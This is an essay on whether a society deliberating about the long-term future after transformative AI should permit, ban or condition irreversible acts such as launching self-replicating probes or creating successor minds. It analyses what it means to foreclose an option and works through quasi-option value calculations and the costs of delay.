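# Permitting or forbidding irreversible first moves before collective deliberation ends

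## The choice between permitting and forbidding early irreversible acts

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change human life as much as farming or industry did. Some writers on the long-term future argue that when such systems arrive, people should at first agree only on a minimal framework, which is a small set of binding rules (such as peace, basic rights and a way of making decisions) that leaves most questions of value open. These writers think people should then take their time deciding what to do with the long-term future. Collective deliberation means both this period and the process people use during it.

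A plan to deliberate before acting assumes that the important choices will still be open when the deliberation ends. That assumption looks doubtful for a few acts. Someone who sends a self-copying spacecraft to another star, or who creates a new kind of mind, may settle a question that everyone else is still discussing. So before it has finished deliberating, the society has to decide whether to permit such acts, forbid them for a while or allow them on conditions.

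### Why leave the largest questions open

The best-known version of the plan comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord about risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *What is existential security*, a forum post made up largely of passages from the book, quotes his three-phase strategy: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is a condition in which the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. Even small annual risks add up, so a civilisation facing a constant risk of one in a thousand each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

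The long reflection is a proposed period of deliberation after people have reduced the gravest risks and before they make irreversible choices. *Long reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, lists advocates' estimates of its length, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the philosopher William MacAskill's 2018 suggestion of perhaps a million years. Entire galaxies recede beyond human reach every year that humanity waits, but Ord replies that the relative loss is rather slow. Critics doubt that humanity could become safe without first making some of the irreversible choices it was supposed to postpone.

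MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a more general idea, which he calls viatopia. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defines it as a waystation, a state of society from which people are on course for a near-best future, even if they cannot yet describe that future. He compares it to the position of a teenager who does not know what career to follow but knows that a good education will keep several open.

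The essay contrasts viatopia with utopianism and protopianism. Utopians design an ideal end state and aim for it. MacAskill thinks their record is a strong reason not to follow them, because each generation's perfect society has looked abhorrent to later ones. "Protopians" (the futurist Kevin Kelly's word) solve the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill has more sympathy for this approach, but he expects the arrival of AI far beyond human ability to bring many huge problems at once, which people will need some way to rank. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes things useful to almost any society, such as material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, along with "preserving optionality" and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes policies for keeping options open, including delaying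 decisions about space and making new forms of global governance explicitly temporary.

Nate Soares, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gives similar advice from a more pessimistic premise. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, posted as So8res (2022), he argued that a small group will probably have to take some drastic step to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists to do it. He said the group should then leave the question of what the future is for to a process that allows for moral growth, rather than decide it themselves. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place two thousand years ago, and sees no reason to think that people today deserve that privilege more. Awkwardly, his plan relies on the same few people who take this momentous step to stop there.

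All three writers fear lock-in, in which an early choice or accident determines some feature of the future for a very long time, whatever later people want. *Carving up the future* gives a historical example of how quickly this can happen. Columbus came back from the Americas in March 1493, and within fifteen months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty that divided the land between them. They had no maps, and nobody had even established that Columbus had found a new continent. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of where the line fell, even though Spain and Portugal later redrew it and Brazil became independent.

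Advanced AI could make lock-in far more durable than any treaty. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it feasible to preserve detailed statements of value and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift, partly because founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An institution run by machines with exact copies of its founding instructions need not drift in that way. This is a claim about feasibility, not a forecast that anyone will do it.

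Lock-in can also happen without a founder who planned it. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure twenty more, then use the twenty to secure forty. The same post warns that a world that commits only to a minimal set of norms could move by similar steps to a much fuller settlement, so a framework may not stay harmless just because it starts small.

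Some people think a degree of early commitment would be healthy. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that the start of the AI transition may be the last time when nobody knows who will end up powerful. People who make deals before they know this tend to share things out for mutual benefit, but once everybody knows who is powerful, those people can ask for more.

### Four acts that strain the plan

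Most decisions about the far future can wait, and some researchers want to postpone even studying them. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a forum post from February 2026, recommends that people working on AI strategy by default postpone work on space governance and AI welfare until AI can help with the research. The post's rough guess is that this will be possible in about five years, with a range from eighteen months to fifteen years. But its list of questions that deserve attention now includes which early actions will be hard to reverse. Postponing works only if people can recognise the exceptions, and four kinds of act are the leading candidates.

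Launching space settlements is one early irreversible act. *How to make the future better* observes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. The way people first divide them could therefore shape the future for a very long time. Even within the solar system, a country or company that grabbed unclaimed resources might gain a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

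A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them on, so a single launch can start an expansion that continues without the launcher. Distance makes this expansion hard to correct. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response.

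Radical self-modification means changing one's own mind or body so deeply that the resulting person may care about different things. This is a problem for the plan because it changes the people deliberating, and someone who has removed a doubt from their own mind may not want it back.

A successor mind is an artificial or heavily altered mind that could have moral claims or take over decisions from existing people. Once such minds exist, switching them off might wrong them, and admitting them to the deliberation might change its result. For example, a party that made ten thousand copies of itself could ask for ten thousand votes.

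The worry about copies has already come up in arguments over who should own the galaxies. A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post that proposes handing out space in rounds, objected that people could break the scheme by cloning themselves between rounds. On the claims of artificial minds, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, in order to keep humans safe. It argues that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by disabling or destroying the other first, and that these rights would let them trade instead.

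If a minimal framework has no rule about any of these acts, a party might be free to go ahead, on the principle that people may do what no rule forbids. But the drafters might simply have left the matter for later, in which case going ahead would pre-empt them.

Suppose instead that the parties pass a ban to keep the matter open. While it lasts, those who want space left alone get their way over those who want to settle it. So the ban may itself be the kind of substantive choice that the framework was supposed to leave until the end, even if the parties think of it as a holding measure that takes no side.

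### A hundred parties and one launch

Suppose a hundred parties, which might be states, companies or communities, have come through the arrival of transformative AI peacefully. They agree to deliberate for fifty years about what to do with everything beyond the solar system, and then vote. Their minimal framework has three rules, none of which covers launches: no party may attack another, every person keeps certain basic rights, and the parties decide common questions by majority vote.

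In year three, Party 7 becomes able to build and launch self-replicating probes. A few others are some years behind, and most are nowhere near. The parties are still split on the main question. Some hope for a galaxy full of people, some want equal shares, some would leave the stars as they are, and many are undecided. Launching the probes would not be an attack on anyone.

Suppose the probe travels at a tenth of the speed of light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a probe that leaves in year three arrives in about year forty-five, five years before the vote. If that probe builds two copies and each copy builds two more, the tenth generation of copies numbers 1,024. If the other parties send a ship after it in year fifty at the same speed, the ship reaches the first star forty-seven years after the probe did. A radio order would travel ten times as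 fast as the probes, but it would stop them only if Party 7 had built them to obey it.

The parties have three possible responses. The first is to permit the launch, either by voting for a rule that allows it or by passing no rule and letting Party 7 proceed. All hundred parties continue deliberating, and any other party that learns to build probes may send its own. When the parties vote in year fifty, the first probes are already at work around another star.

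Or they can forbid the launch for a time. Such a ban is a moratorium, and the date, finding or vote that ends it is its exit condition. The parties might let the ban run until the vote in year fifty, or until they understand the dangers of expansion better. They might also start with a much shorter ban and extend it as needed. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes a country that pauses frontier AI development for one month, finds it needs longer, and extends the pause by a month or a few months at a time. A ban could also last much longer. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, reported in Axios' *First look* (July 2026), recommends an international deal to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. It describes a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Whatever the length of the ban, the hundred parties need a way to detect a hidden launch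 site and an agreed response if they find one.

The remaining option is to let Party 7 launch on conditions. Under the nightwatchman proposal, the most detailed example, every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent overseer, which would keep enough power in the new colony that nobody there could defeat it. The overseer would stop further probes from leaving without a copy of it and enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists would govern themselves in other matters. The overseers would accept changes to the code from legitimate authorities, so Party 7's probes could leave in year three and still be subject to the vote in year fifty, although changes would reach distant colonies late.

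Forethought concedes that this scheme is itself a lock-in event, and that designing the overseer properly might mean delaying launches until people have reflected enough. The proposal's backers would probably oppose it if engineers could not give strong guarantees that the overseer would enforce only the narrow code.

Conditions can also limit how far a party expands. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests allocating the first thousand light years now and leaving each later shell, also a thousand light years deep, to some future contest or civic process. Under such a rule, Party 7 could launch in year three towards whatever share of the nearest shell the parties had granted it, provided its probes stopped copying themselves at the boundary.

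## What it means for an act to foreclose options

A society that wants special rules for a few acts needs a narrower idea than irreversibility, which also applies to ordinary acts. Opponents of Party 7's launch would probably call it irreversible, and they would be right. But the meeting at which Party 7 discussed the launch was also irreversible, because nobody who attended can get the hour back.

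### Why "irreversible" covers too much

Any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the examples of a man who plays tennis instead of working and an oil project in Alaska that starts five years late. Both involve a permanent loss, because the time cannot be recovered. Similarly, a later government can tear up a highway built in May, but nobody can go back and use the land for something else that May.

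Permanent losses can also be trivial. Sunstein mentions wisdom teeth, which do not grow back but which nobody thinks need special protection. In *Irreversible Losses*, the political theorist Spiekermann (2019) asks why people worry about the Great Barrier Reef but not about a filled-in local pond, which may be just as hard to restore. He thinks the answer requires a theory of what future generations will value, but nobody knows how they will choose to live. He sees this ignorance as a reason to avoid narrowing their options. In *Irreversible loss*, Spiekermann (2022) adds that people care about some goods lasting beyond their own lives, and that they may owe it to later generations to preserve them.

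Scientists often rely on the word "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues screened the full text of 996 articles for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2025) and found 91 that made substantial use of "reversible" or "irreversible". About three-quarters of these gave no explicit definition.

Official definitions differ too. The fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, counted a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change itself took. The sixth compares the recovery time with the timescale of interest. Suppose pollution ruins a lake in ten years and the lake would need two hundred to recover. The damage is irreversible under the older definition. Under the newer one, it is irreversible for someone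 planning fifty years ahead but not a thousand.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, examines the use of the word in writing on sustainable development and on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. He distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what sort of thing each applies to and whether it only describes that thing or also partly evaluates it.

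"Irreversible" has different meanings in different fields, and someone who switches between them can make an ordinary physical fact sound like an emergency. In thermodynamics, nearly every real process is irreversible, so calling one irreversible is not a criticism. Economists call an investment irreversible if the investor cannot recover the money, so spending on advertising is irreversible and buying bonds is not. In medicine, some definitions of death require an irreversible loss of brain function, and Cole argues in *The reversibility of death* that this requirement is ambiguous.

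### A definition with four parameters

An act forecloses an option if other people can no longer reach an outcome they could have chosen before, even by taking on the greatest burden they could bear. If they can still undo the effects, but only with great expense or effort or after a long delay, the act is merely hard to reverse. Telling the two apart requires specifying which option disappears, who loses it, for how long, and what it would take to restore it.

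Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, uses similar variables. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what is lost. The definition here also includes who loses the option, because the people who could restore something are often not the people who miss it.

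The lost option is hard to name because people may value a thing either for what it does or for being that particular thing. For Verbruggen, how substitutable a thing is depends on how much weight each kind of value gets. Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm follow much the same distinction. The first, from environmental economics, concerns lost flexibility. Someone who acts now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and it can be worth paying to keep that chance. (The arithmetic is in the next section.) The second, from environmental ethics, concerns the loss of something that has no real substitute, such as a species of tiger. Sunstein argues that a sum of money does not replace such a thing, though he adds that it is not infinitely valuable and that people trade such things off all the time.

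The two conceptions can lead to different judgments of the same launch. If Party 7 takes the nearest uninhabited star system, a party that wants room for more people loses little, because plenty of others remain that are about as good. But a party that values that system as nature left it loses something no other system can replace.

Whether an act forecloses an option depends partly on who loses it, because some people can't afford to undo what others can. If a company fills in the only harbour on a poor island, the islanders may never be able to afford to dredge it, although the mainland government could do it in a year. The islanders have lost their harbour unless someone else decides to help.

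The right period for judging whether an act forecloses an option depends on what people are trying to protect. Buhr and colleagues found that two influential studies of climate tipping points used a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years and an "ethical time horizon" of a thousand or ten thousand. For a society that is deliberating, the important date is the end of the deliberation. A vote in year fifty can still choose an option that was closed in year three and reopened by year forty, but it can't choose one that an earlier act closed for good.

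*Reversal Costs* (Mielniczuk and Pi, 2016) defines a reversal cost as the cost of undoing a decision and suggests that such costs underlie every decision people make. They can fall over time, since later generations will probably be richer and know more, but they can also rise steeply, as they would with a machine that copies itself.

Under this definition, whether Party 7's launch forecloses an option depends on the option and on whether the probe obeys radio orders. Suppose it does. The signal takes four years, so the other parties must send the order by about year forty-one to stop the probe before it arrives in year forty-five. An order sent after the vote in year fifty arrives nine years after the probe has started digging. By then the launch has permanently foreclosed everybody's option of leaving that star system untouched. The parties can still share out the more distant stars however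 they like, because the order also stops the probe's copies. But if Party 7 built the probe to ignore orders, the launch may have foreclosed that option too, on the day the probe left.

### Three ways for an option to stay closed

An option may stay closed because nobody can restore it (physical irreversibility), because nobody has the power to (institutional irreversibility), or because nobody wants to any more (motivational irreversibility). Each kind calls for a different remedy.

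Nuclear waste planners distinguish physical from institutional limits on undoing a choice. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, a doctoral dissertation, explains that planners of underground waste stores use "retrievability" for the possibility of getting the waste out again and "reversibility" for the possibility of changing decisions made while building the store. A country could have one without the other if it buried canisters that were easy to remove but banned their removal, or if it kept every decision open to review but covered the canisters in concrete. *Reversibility* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, also distinguishes the ability to reverse a decision from actually reversing it.

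Institutional irreversibility often builds up without anyone planning it. The dissertation describes a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they find out, it is hard to change. This happens fastest when a technology needs large units, long construction times, a lot of capital and extensive infrastructure, and when a few central bodies make the decisions and employ most of the experts. Nuclear power has most of these features, and a space settlement programme probably would too.

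Motivational irreversibility is the least obvious of the three, because nobody objects afterwards. A 1989 American court case shows a mild form. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead, including any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", but it does not require them to act on what they learn. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, considered why a court might still stop work until an agency had finished its study. The agency could cancel the project later, but Breyer doubted that it would, because people may have a deep "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". In his view, the harm begins when officials make up their minds without the analysis. A society takes the same risk when it lets someone start building before it has finished deliberating.

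In stronger cases the act changes what people want. Suppose all the members of Party 7 alter their brains so that they no longer care whether anyone lives on Earth. They still have the equipment to reverse the procedure, and no law forbids using it, but they see no reason to.

It is debatable whether this forecloses anything. Education, migration and growing up also change what people want, often permanently, and the economist Robin Hanson objects that ordinary social change is often irreversible too. If every lasting change of mind counts, the definition is no more useful than the word it was meant to replace. But the members' contentment after the procedure is not evidence that their earlier concern was mistaken, because the procedure would have left them content either way. It is reasonable to count cases in which the act itself removes the wish, and to exclude those in which people changed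 their minds through argument or experience and could have concluded otherwise. Some cases will fall in between, such as that of a child raised within a single doctrine.

### Five test cases

Whether an act forecloses an option depends on how we describe the option. Sunstein points out that people can restore lost forests, sometimes at great expense. If a company fells an old forest and the option is "woodland on this hill", the felling is hard to reverse. If the option is "thousand-year-old trees on this hill", nobody can have it again for a thousand years, however much they spend. Both descriptions are accurate, so a dispute about whether the felling was irreversible may be a dispute about what the forest was for.

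A species that dies out while a laboratory holds its frozen DNA is a harder case, because whether the loss is permanent depends on technology that may never work. Someone would have to produce living young, raise them without parents of their own kind and find them somewhere to live. Even if this worked, the new population might fill the old one's role in its habitat without satisfying people who valued an unbroken wild lineage. Until somebody has shown that restoration works, it seems safer to treat the species as lost. Otherwise, anyone could excuse any act by promising a future invention. Climate researchers have had a similar argument about plans to overshoot a temperature target and then remove carbon dioxide from the air. Buhr and colleagues cite a researcher who notes that a change can be reversible in principle but not in practice.

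An entrenched constitution is hard to change because many people must agree, not because of any physical obstacle. Amending the United States Constitution requires the approval of three-quarters of the states, so a coalition with 80 per cent of them may be able to change a clause that a coalition with 60 per cent cannot. A revolution may overturn even a clause that no lawful procedure can change, though not without harm. The main way around entrenched clauses has been to reinterpret them, but exact enforcement by AI could end that. A constitution that is hard to reverse today might then become option-foreclosing even if its text stayed the same.

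Engineers can remove a dam and let the river flow again, but they cannot bring back the community of a village the dam may have drowned, whose residents moved away and died. A dam also becomes harder to remove as towns come to depend on its water and power, so one that people could have taken down cheaply in its second year may be politically impossible to remove in its fiftieth. Even after the dam is gone, someone who valued the river for its wildness may not accept the restored river as a replacement.

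A public promise looks like the weakest of the five. If Party 7 promises not to launch before the vote, it can break its word the next morning and lose only its reputation. The promise forecloses nothing by itself, but actions that others take because of it might. If Party 12 dismantles its own launch site because it believed the promise, and cannot afford to rebuild, it has lost an option it would otherwise have had in year fifty.

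### Whether doing nothing can foreclose an option

The definition refers to acts, but waiting can also foreclose options. A species may go extinct while a government waits for complete evidence before protecting it. Sunstein makes the same point about climate change, since some of the gases people emit while gathering more information stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

An order to stop can do irreversible harm too. For some years, American appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that a judge should normally halt a project that threatened it. They made an exception when halting the project would itself cause irreparable damage. For instance, if crews needed a logging road to remove diseased trees, closing the road could let the infection spread through national forests. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on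 each side.

So an omission can foreclose an option, provided that somebody could have acted in time. This doesn't bring back the original difficulty, even though everyone is always failing to do countless things. Most omissions close nothing that anyone wanted, or leave the option open for next year, and we can sort them by the same four parameters as acts. If the hundred parties wait fifty years, they permanently lose access to a small share of the galaxies, but they can still reach the nearest star. An eighty-year-old who hoped to see the first settlement loses that chance entirely.

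People who are waiting can usually change their minds until the option expires, whereas Party 7 cannot recall a probe that ignores orders once it has been launched. This difference favours waiting when the deadline is distant and somebody is watching it, but it does not help people who do not know that a deadline exists.

### A short test

These questions can be put to any proposed act, and then to the alternative of waiting:

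1. What outcome would it put out of reach, and does anyone in the deliberation want that outcome or seem likely to want it later?
2. Who could have brought the outcome about before, and who could still do so afterwards?
3. Will it still be out of reach when the deliberation ends, and for how long after that?
4. What would those people have to pay to restore it, using methods that already work?
5. Is the obstacle physical, a lack of power, or a wish that the act itself removed?

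An act forecloses an option if people would still want the outcome when the deliberation ends but could not restore it through any sacrifice they could bear. This also applies if they no longer want the outcome because of the act itself. If they could restore it, but only with great sacrifice or after a long delay, the act is hard to reverse. Asking whether people would still want the outcome (Question 1) rules out the wisdom teeth and most of the ponds, but it will miss any option that nobody has thought of yet.

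## The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

Two economics papers showed how to value the flexibility people lose when they make an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that destroys a natural area, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. If the government keeps the forest, it can still build the road in ten years, but once it builds the road it cannot get the old forest back. This is a reason to lean towards keeping the forest even if the two choices look equally good today.

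### The two-period model

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now, later or never, and development is permanent. The planner learns what the land will be worth in each use only at the start of the second period.

Write B1 and B2 for the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. Let θ be the unknown fact, and let E mean the average over its possible values. The planner can then compare three totals:

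- Develop now: B1(1) + E[B2(1, θ)]
- Preserve now, then choose after learning θ: B1(0) + E[max{B2(0, θ), B2(1, θ)}]
- Preserve now, then choose without learning θ: B1(0) + max{E[B2(0, θ)], E[B2(1, θ)]}

Quasi-option value is the second total minus the third. It is how much the ability to use later information adds to the value of not acting irreversibly now. It is never negative, because a planner who picks the best use after seeing the facts does at least as well as one who must pick a single use for every case. It does not depend on risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher concluded that in such cases efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat.

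### Settling now or later

Suppose the hundred parties treat settling space as a single yes-or-no choice. Settling has a 0.6 probability of turning out well, an outcome they value at +100, and a 0.4 probability of turning out badly, an outcome they value at −100. Staying at home is worth 0 either way. The expected value of settling now is 60 − 40 = 20. If they wait, they lose 5 per cent of any gain.

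If they learn the truth by waiting, they settle only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 60 = 57. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble later, which is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, so it would have been better to settle at once for an expected 20.

Most real inquiries fall between these extremes. Suppose the parties wait for a report that is right with probability *a*, whether settling is good or bad, and settle only if the report is favourable. They gain 100 if settling is good and the report is right, and lose 100 if settling is bad and the report is wrong. Their expected gain is 60*a* − 40(1 − *a*), or 100*a* − 40, which the delay reduces to 0.95(100*a* − 40). Waiting is better than settling now if *a* exceeds about 0.61.

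| Accuracy of the report | Value of waiting | Value of settling now |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 19 | 20 |
| 70 per cent | 28.5 | 20 |
| 80 per cent | 38 | 20 |
| 90 per cent | 47.5 | 20 |
| Always right | 57 | 20 |

The parties could also ask how likely the bad outcome must be before waiting makes sense. *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) gives formulas for this. With the numbers above, parties that had to choose now or never should settle if the chance of a bad outcome was below 50 per cent. If they could wait for a certain answer, they should settle at once only if that chance was below about 5 per cent. Between these thresholds, settling at once is better than never settling, but waiting is better still.

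Economists developed a similar idea about business investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, found that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in a 1994 book, comparing a chance to invest with a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds a factory today uses up that right, and the price of its product may then fall.

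Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that quasi-option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, although Fisher had argued that they were the same. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning, which is 57 − 19 = 38 in the example with a perfect report. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan when waiting is possible minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never, which is 57 − 20 = 37.

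Mixing up the two can lead to the wrong decision, even though they differ by only one. With a 70 per cent accurate report, quasi-option value is 28.5 − 19 = 9.5. Someone who compared that with the 20 from settling now would settle, although waiting is worth 28.5. They would be forgetting that parties who wait can still settle later even if they learn nothing, which alone is worth 19. Traeger's rule is to add this 19 to the quasi-option value before comparing the total with the value of settling now.

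### When waiting has no value

The argument for delay holds only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and the parties can learn more by waiting. The OECD lists all three conditions in its account of quasi-option value. If no inquiry can reduce the parties' uncertainty, they gain nothing by putting off the choice.

Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Heyes and Kapur note that most work since 1974 has assumed that information simply arrives with time. But fifty years of study on Earth might reveal very little about how a colony around another star would govern itself. In that case, a small trial would be better than either waiting or committing everything. If the parties could learn everything they needed by committing 1 per cent of the stake now, they could expect 0.2 from the trial and about 56.4 from choosing well with the rest. This is almost as much as they could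 expect if they had the same information without a trial. However, the trial has to stay small, and a probe that copies itself may spread beyond the original commitment.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A country that spends heavily on pollution controls may later learn that the pollution was harmless and have no other use for the equipment. Heyes and Kapur report that allowing for such sunk costs makes the best policy less conservationist. A war or a collapse during the wait could cause a bigger loss by ending the parties' chance to settle at all. If a perfect report is on the way, they should still wait unless the risk of losing that chance is above about 65 per cent. If the report is right 70 per cent of the time, the limit drops to about 30 per cent.

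Results are less clear-cut when people choose how much to do rather than whether to do it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions about all-or-nothing development had to change when development could be partial. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for holding back applies more widely than many economists had thought, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another. A plausible reason is that expecting to know more makes the future look safer, so people who want a steady standard of living feel free to use up more today.

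Postponed decisions also pile up. Heyes and Kapur study a planner who can carry out only so many projects at a time. The planner may never find a good moment to return to a postponed project, or may return to it only by delaying a newer one. They find that this adds to the value of deciding early, and that the added value grows with the expected importance of future projects. A society that put off decisions about space, new minds and self-modification until the same vote in year fifty could have this problem.

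Another assumption of the model is that keeping an option open never hurts the person who has it. This is false for promises that are useful only because nobody can take them back.

### Facts and values

So far the uncertainty has been about facts, such as whether colonies would stay peaceful. But the parties might know exactly what a settled galaxy would look like and still not know whether it would be good. Economists have partly addressed this case by studying uncertainty about what later people will want, for instance in *Uncertain future preferences and conservation*. But what later people will want is also a fact, which can be learned by waiting, and whether they will be right to want it is a separate question.

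The same arithmetic applies if deliberation works like the report, meaning that people are more likely to end up in favour of settling if settling is good. That seems a modest requirement, since 61 per cent is not much better than a coin toss. But nobody can check whether deliberation meets it, because we can't compare ethical conclusions with known answers the way we compare forecasts with the weather. The parties would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a conclusion survives the strongest criticism, or whether groups that started with very different views reach it independently.

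A poor deliberation can be worse than none. If it produces only a report, the parties can ignore a bad one and settle anyway, for a value of 19. But if they have bound themselves to obey a vote that is no more reliable than a coin toss, waiting and then obeying it is worth 9.5, less than half the value of settling at once.

Quasi-option value comes from the chance to learn something before choosing, so disagreement without uncertainty doesn't create it. Suppose sixty parties are sure they want settlement, forty are equally sure they don't, and nobody will ever change their mind. Adding up their interests might still give 20, but waiting would reveal nothing new, so as far as learning goes it is worth 19. The parties might use the time to strike a bargain, such as leaving part of the sky alone, which would be a good reason to wait but a separate one from quasi-option value.

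The calculation also assumes that everyone can measure good and bad outcomes on one scale. A party that sees settlement as desecration might put the bad outcome at −150 or −1,000, and there is no agreed way to decide who is right. This disagreement does not change the value of waiting for a perfect report, because parties with such a report never settle in the bad case. Waiting is worth 57 however bad that case would be, while settling now is already worth nothing at −150.

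I would therefore keep the model for questions of value, but it supports waiting only to the extent that people have reason to trust their deliberation.

### What delay costs in galaxies

In the example, the parties lose 5 per cent by waiting. For space settlement, the actual loss from waiting looks enormous or tiny depending on how one measures it.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential human lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He took the supercluster to contain about 10^13 stars, and estimated that advanced computers running on the energy of one star could simulate about 10^25 human minds at once. On these figures, each second of delay loses the potential for about 10^29 human lives. If only biological people count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential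 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that avoiding catastrophe matters more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they offer, whereas a catastrophe that stopped humanity from ever settling them would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

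Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, puts the boundary in the same place. About three galaxies cross it every year. Ord had already described this yearly loss, one part in five billion, as slow in *The Precipice*. A million years of delay would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, a hundred million years about 2 per cent and a billion years about 20 per cent. The proportions are much the same for ships as slow as about 2 per cent of the speed of light. Ord warns that these results depend on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion did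 not keep accelerating, there would be no such boundary.

The hundred parties would therefore lose about 150 of 20 billion galaxies, or one part in a hundred million, by deliberating for fifty years. They would have to wait roughly 250 million years to lose 5 per cent. If lost galaxies were the only downside of waiting, the accuracy required of the report would exceed 60 per cent by only about two billionths.

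Other losses from waiting could raise the figure again. A civilisation that runs a one in a thousand risk of destruction every year has about a 5 per cent chance of not surviving fifty years. If spreading to other stars would have removed that risk, 5 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the loss from waiting after all. This is a good reason to make civilisation safe before beginning the long reflection, as in Ord's three phases.

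The conclusion also depends on treating a benefit in fifty years as worth the same as one today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, even a perfect report in year fifty is worth only about 14 now, so the parties should settle at once. They could justify waiting at most about 37 years for one. Governments often discount money like this. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually think it wrong to discount moral goods, and it does seem odd that a person's happiness should matter less because they were born later.

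### What delay costs the living

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). At that rate, some three billion would die during fifty years of deliberation. But a death counts against waiting only if acting sooner would have prevented it. Sending a probe to another star would not prevent deaths on Earth, so postponing it would do little harm to people alive now, apart from disappointing those who had hoped to go or to watch. Postponing AI that could transform medicine, or changes to the body that could stop ageing, could mean that people die who would otherwise have been saved.

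Bostrom's paper on superintelligence deliberately considers only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would lower their death rate to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they already have. Many people would refuse that bet, and reasonably so. Bostrom later considers models in which extra years matter less to people who already have many.

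He then assumes that the risk falls as safety research continues, and finds that the best wait is less than ten years in most cases. The wait is longest when progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. When the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice is never to launch. If developers can also test the system as they go, they should launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This is an argument for making the end of a moratorium depend on a finding rather than a date.

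These numbers exclude everyone who might live later, and Bostrom says an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors too. His 2003 paper had already found that the two outlooks diverge. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible over all time should always choose safety over speed, while someone concerned with existing people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that people are dying of old age. Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

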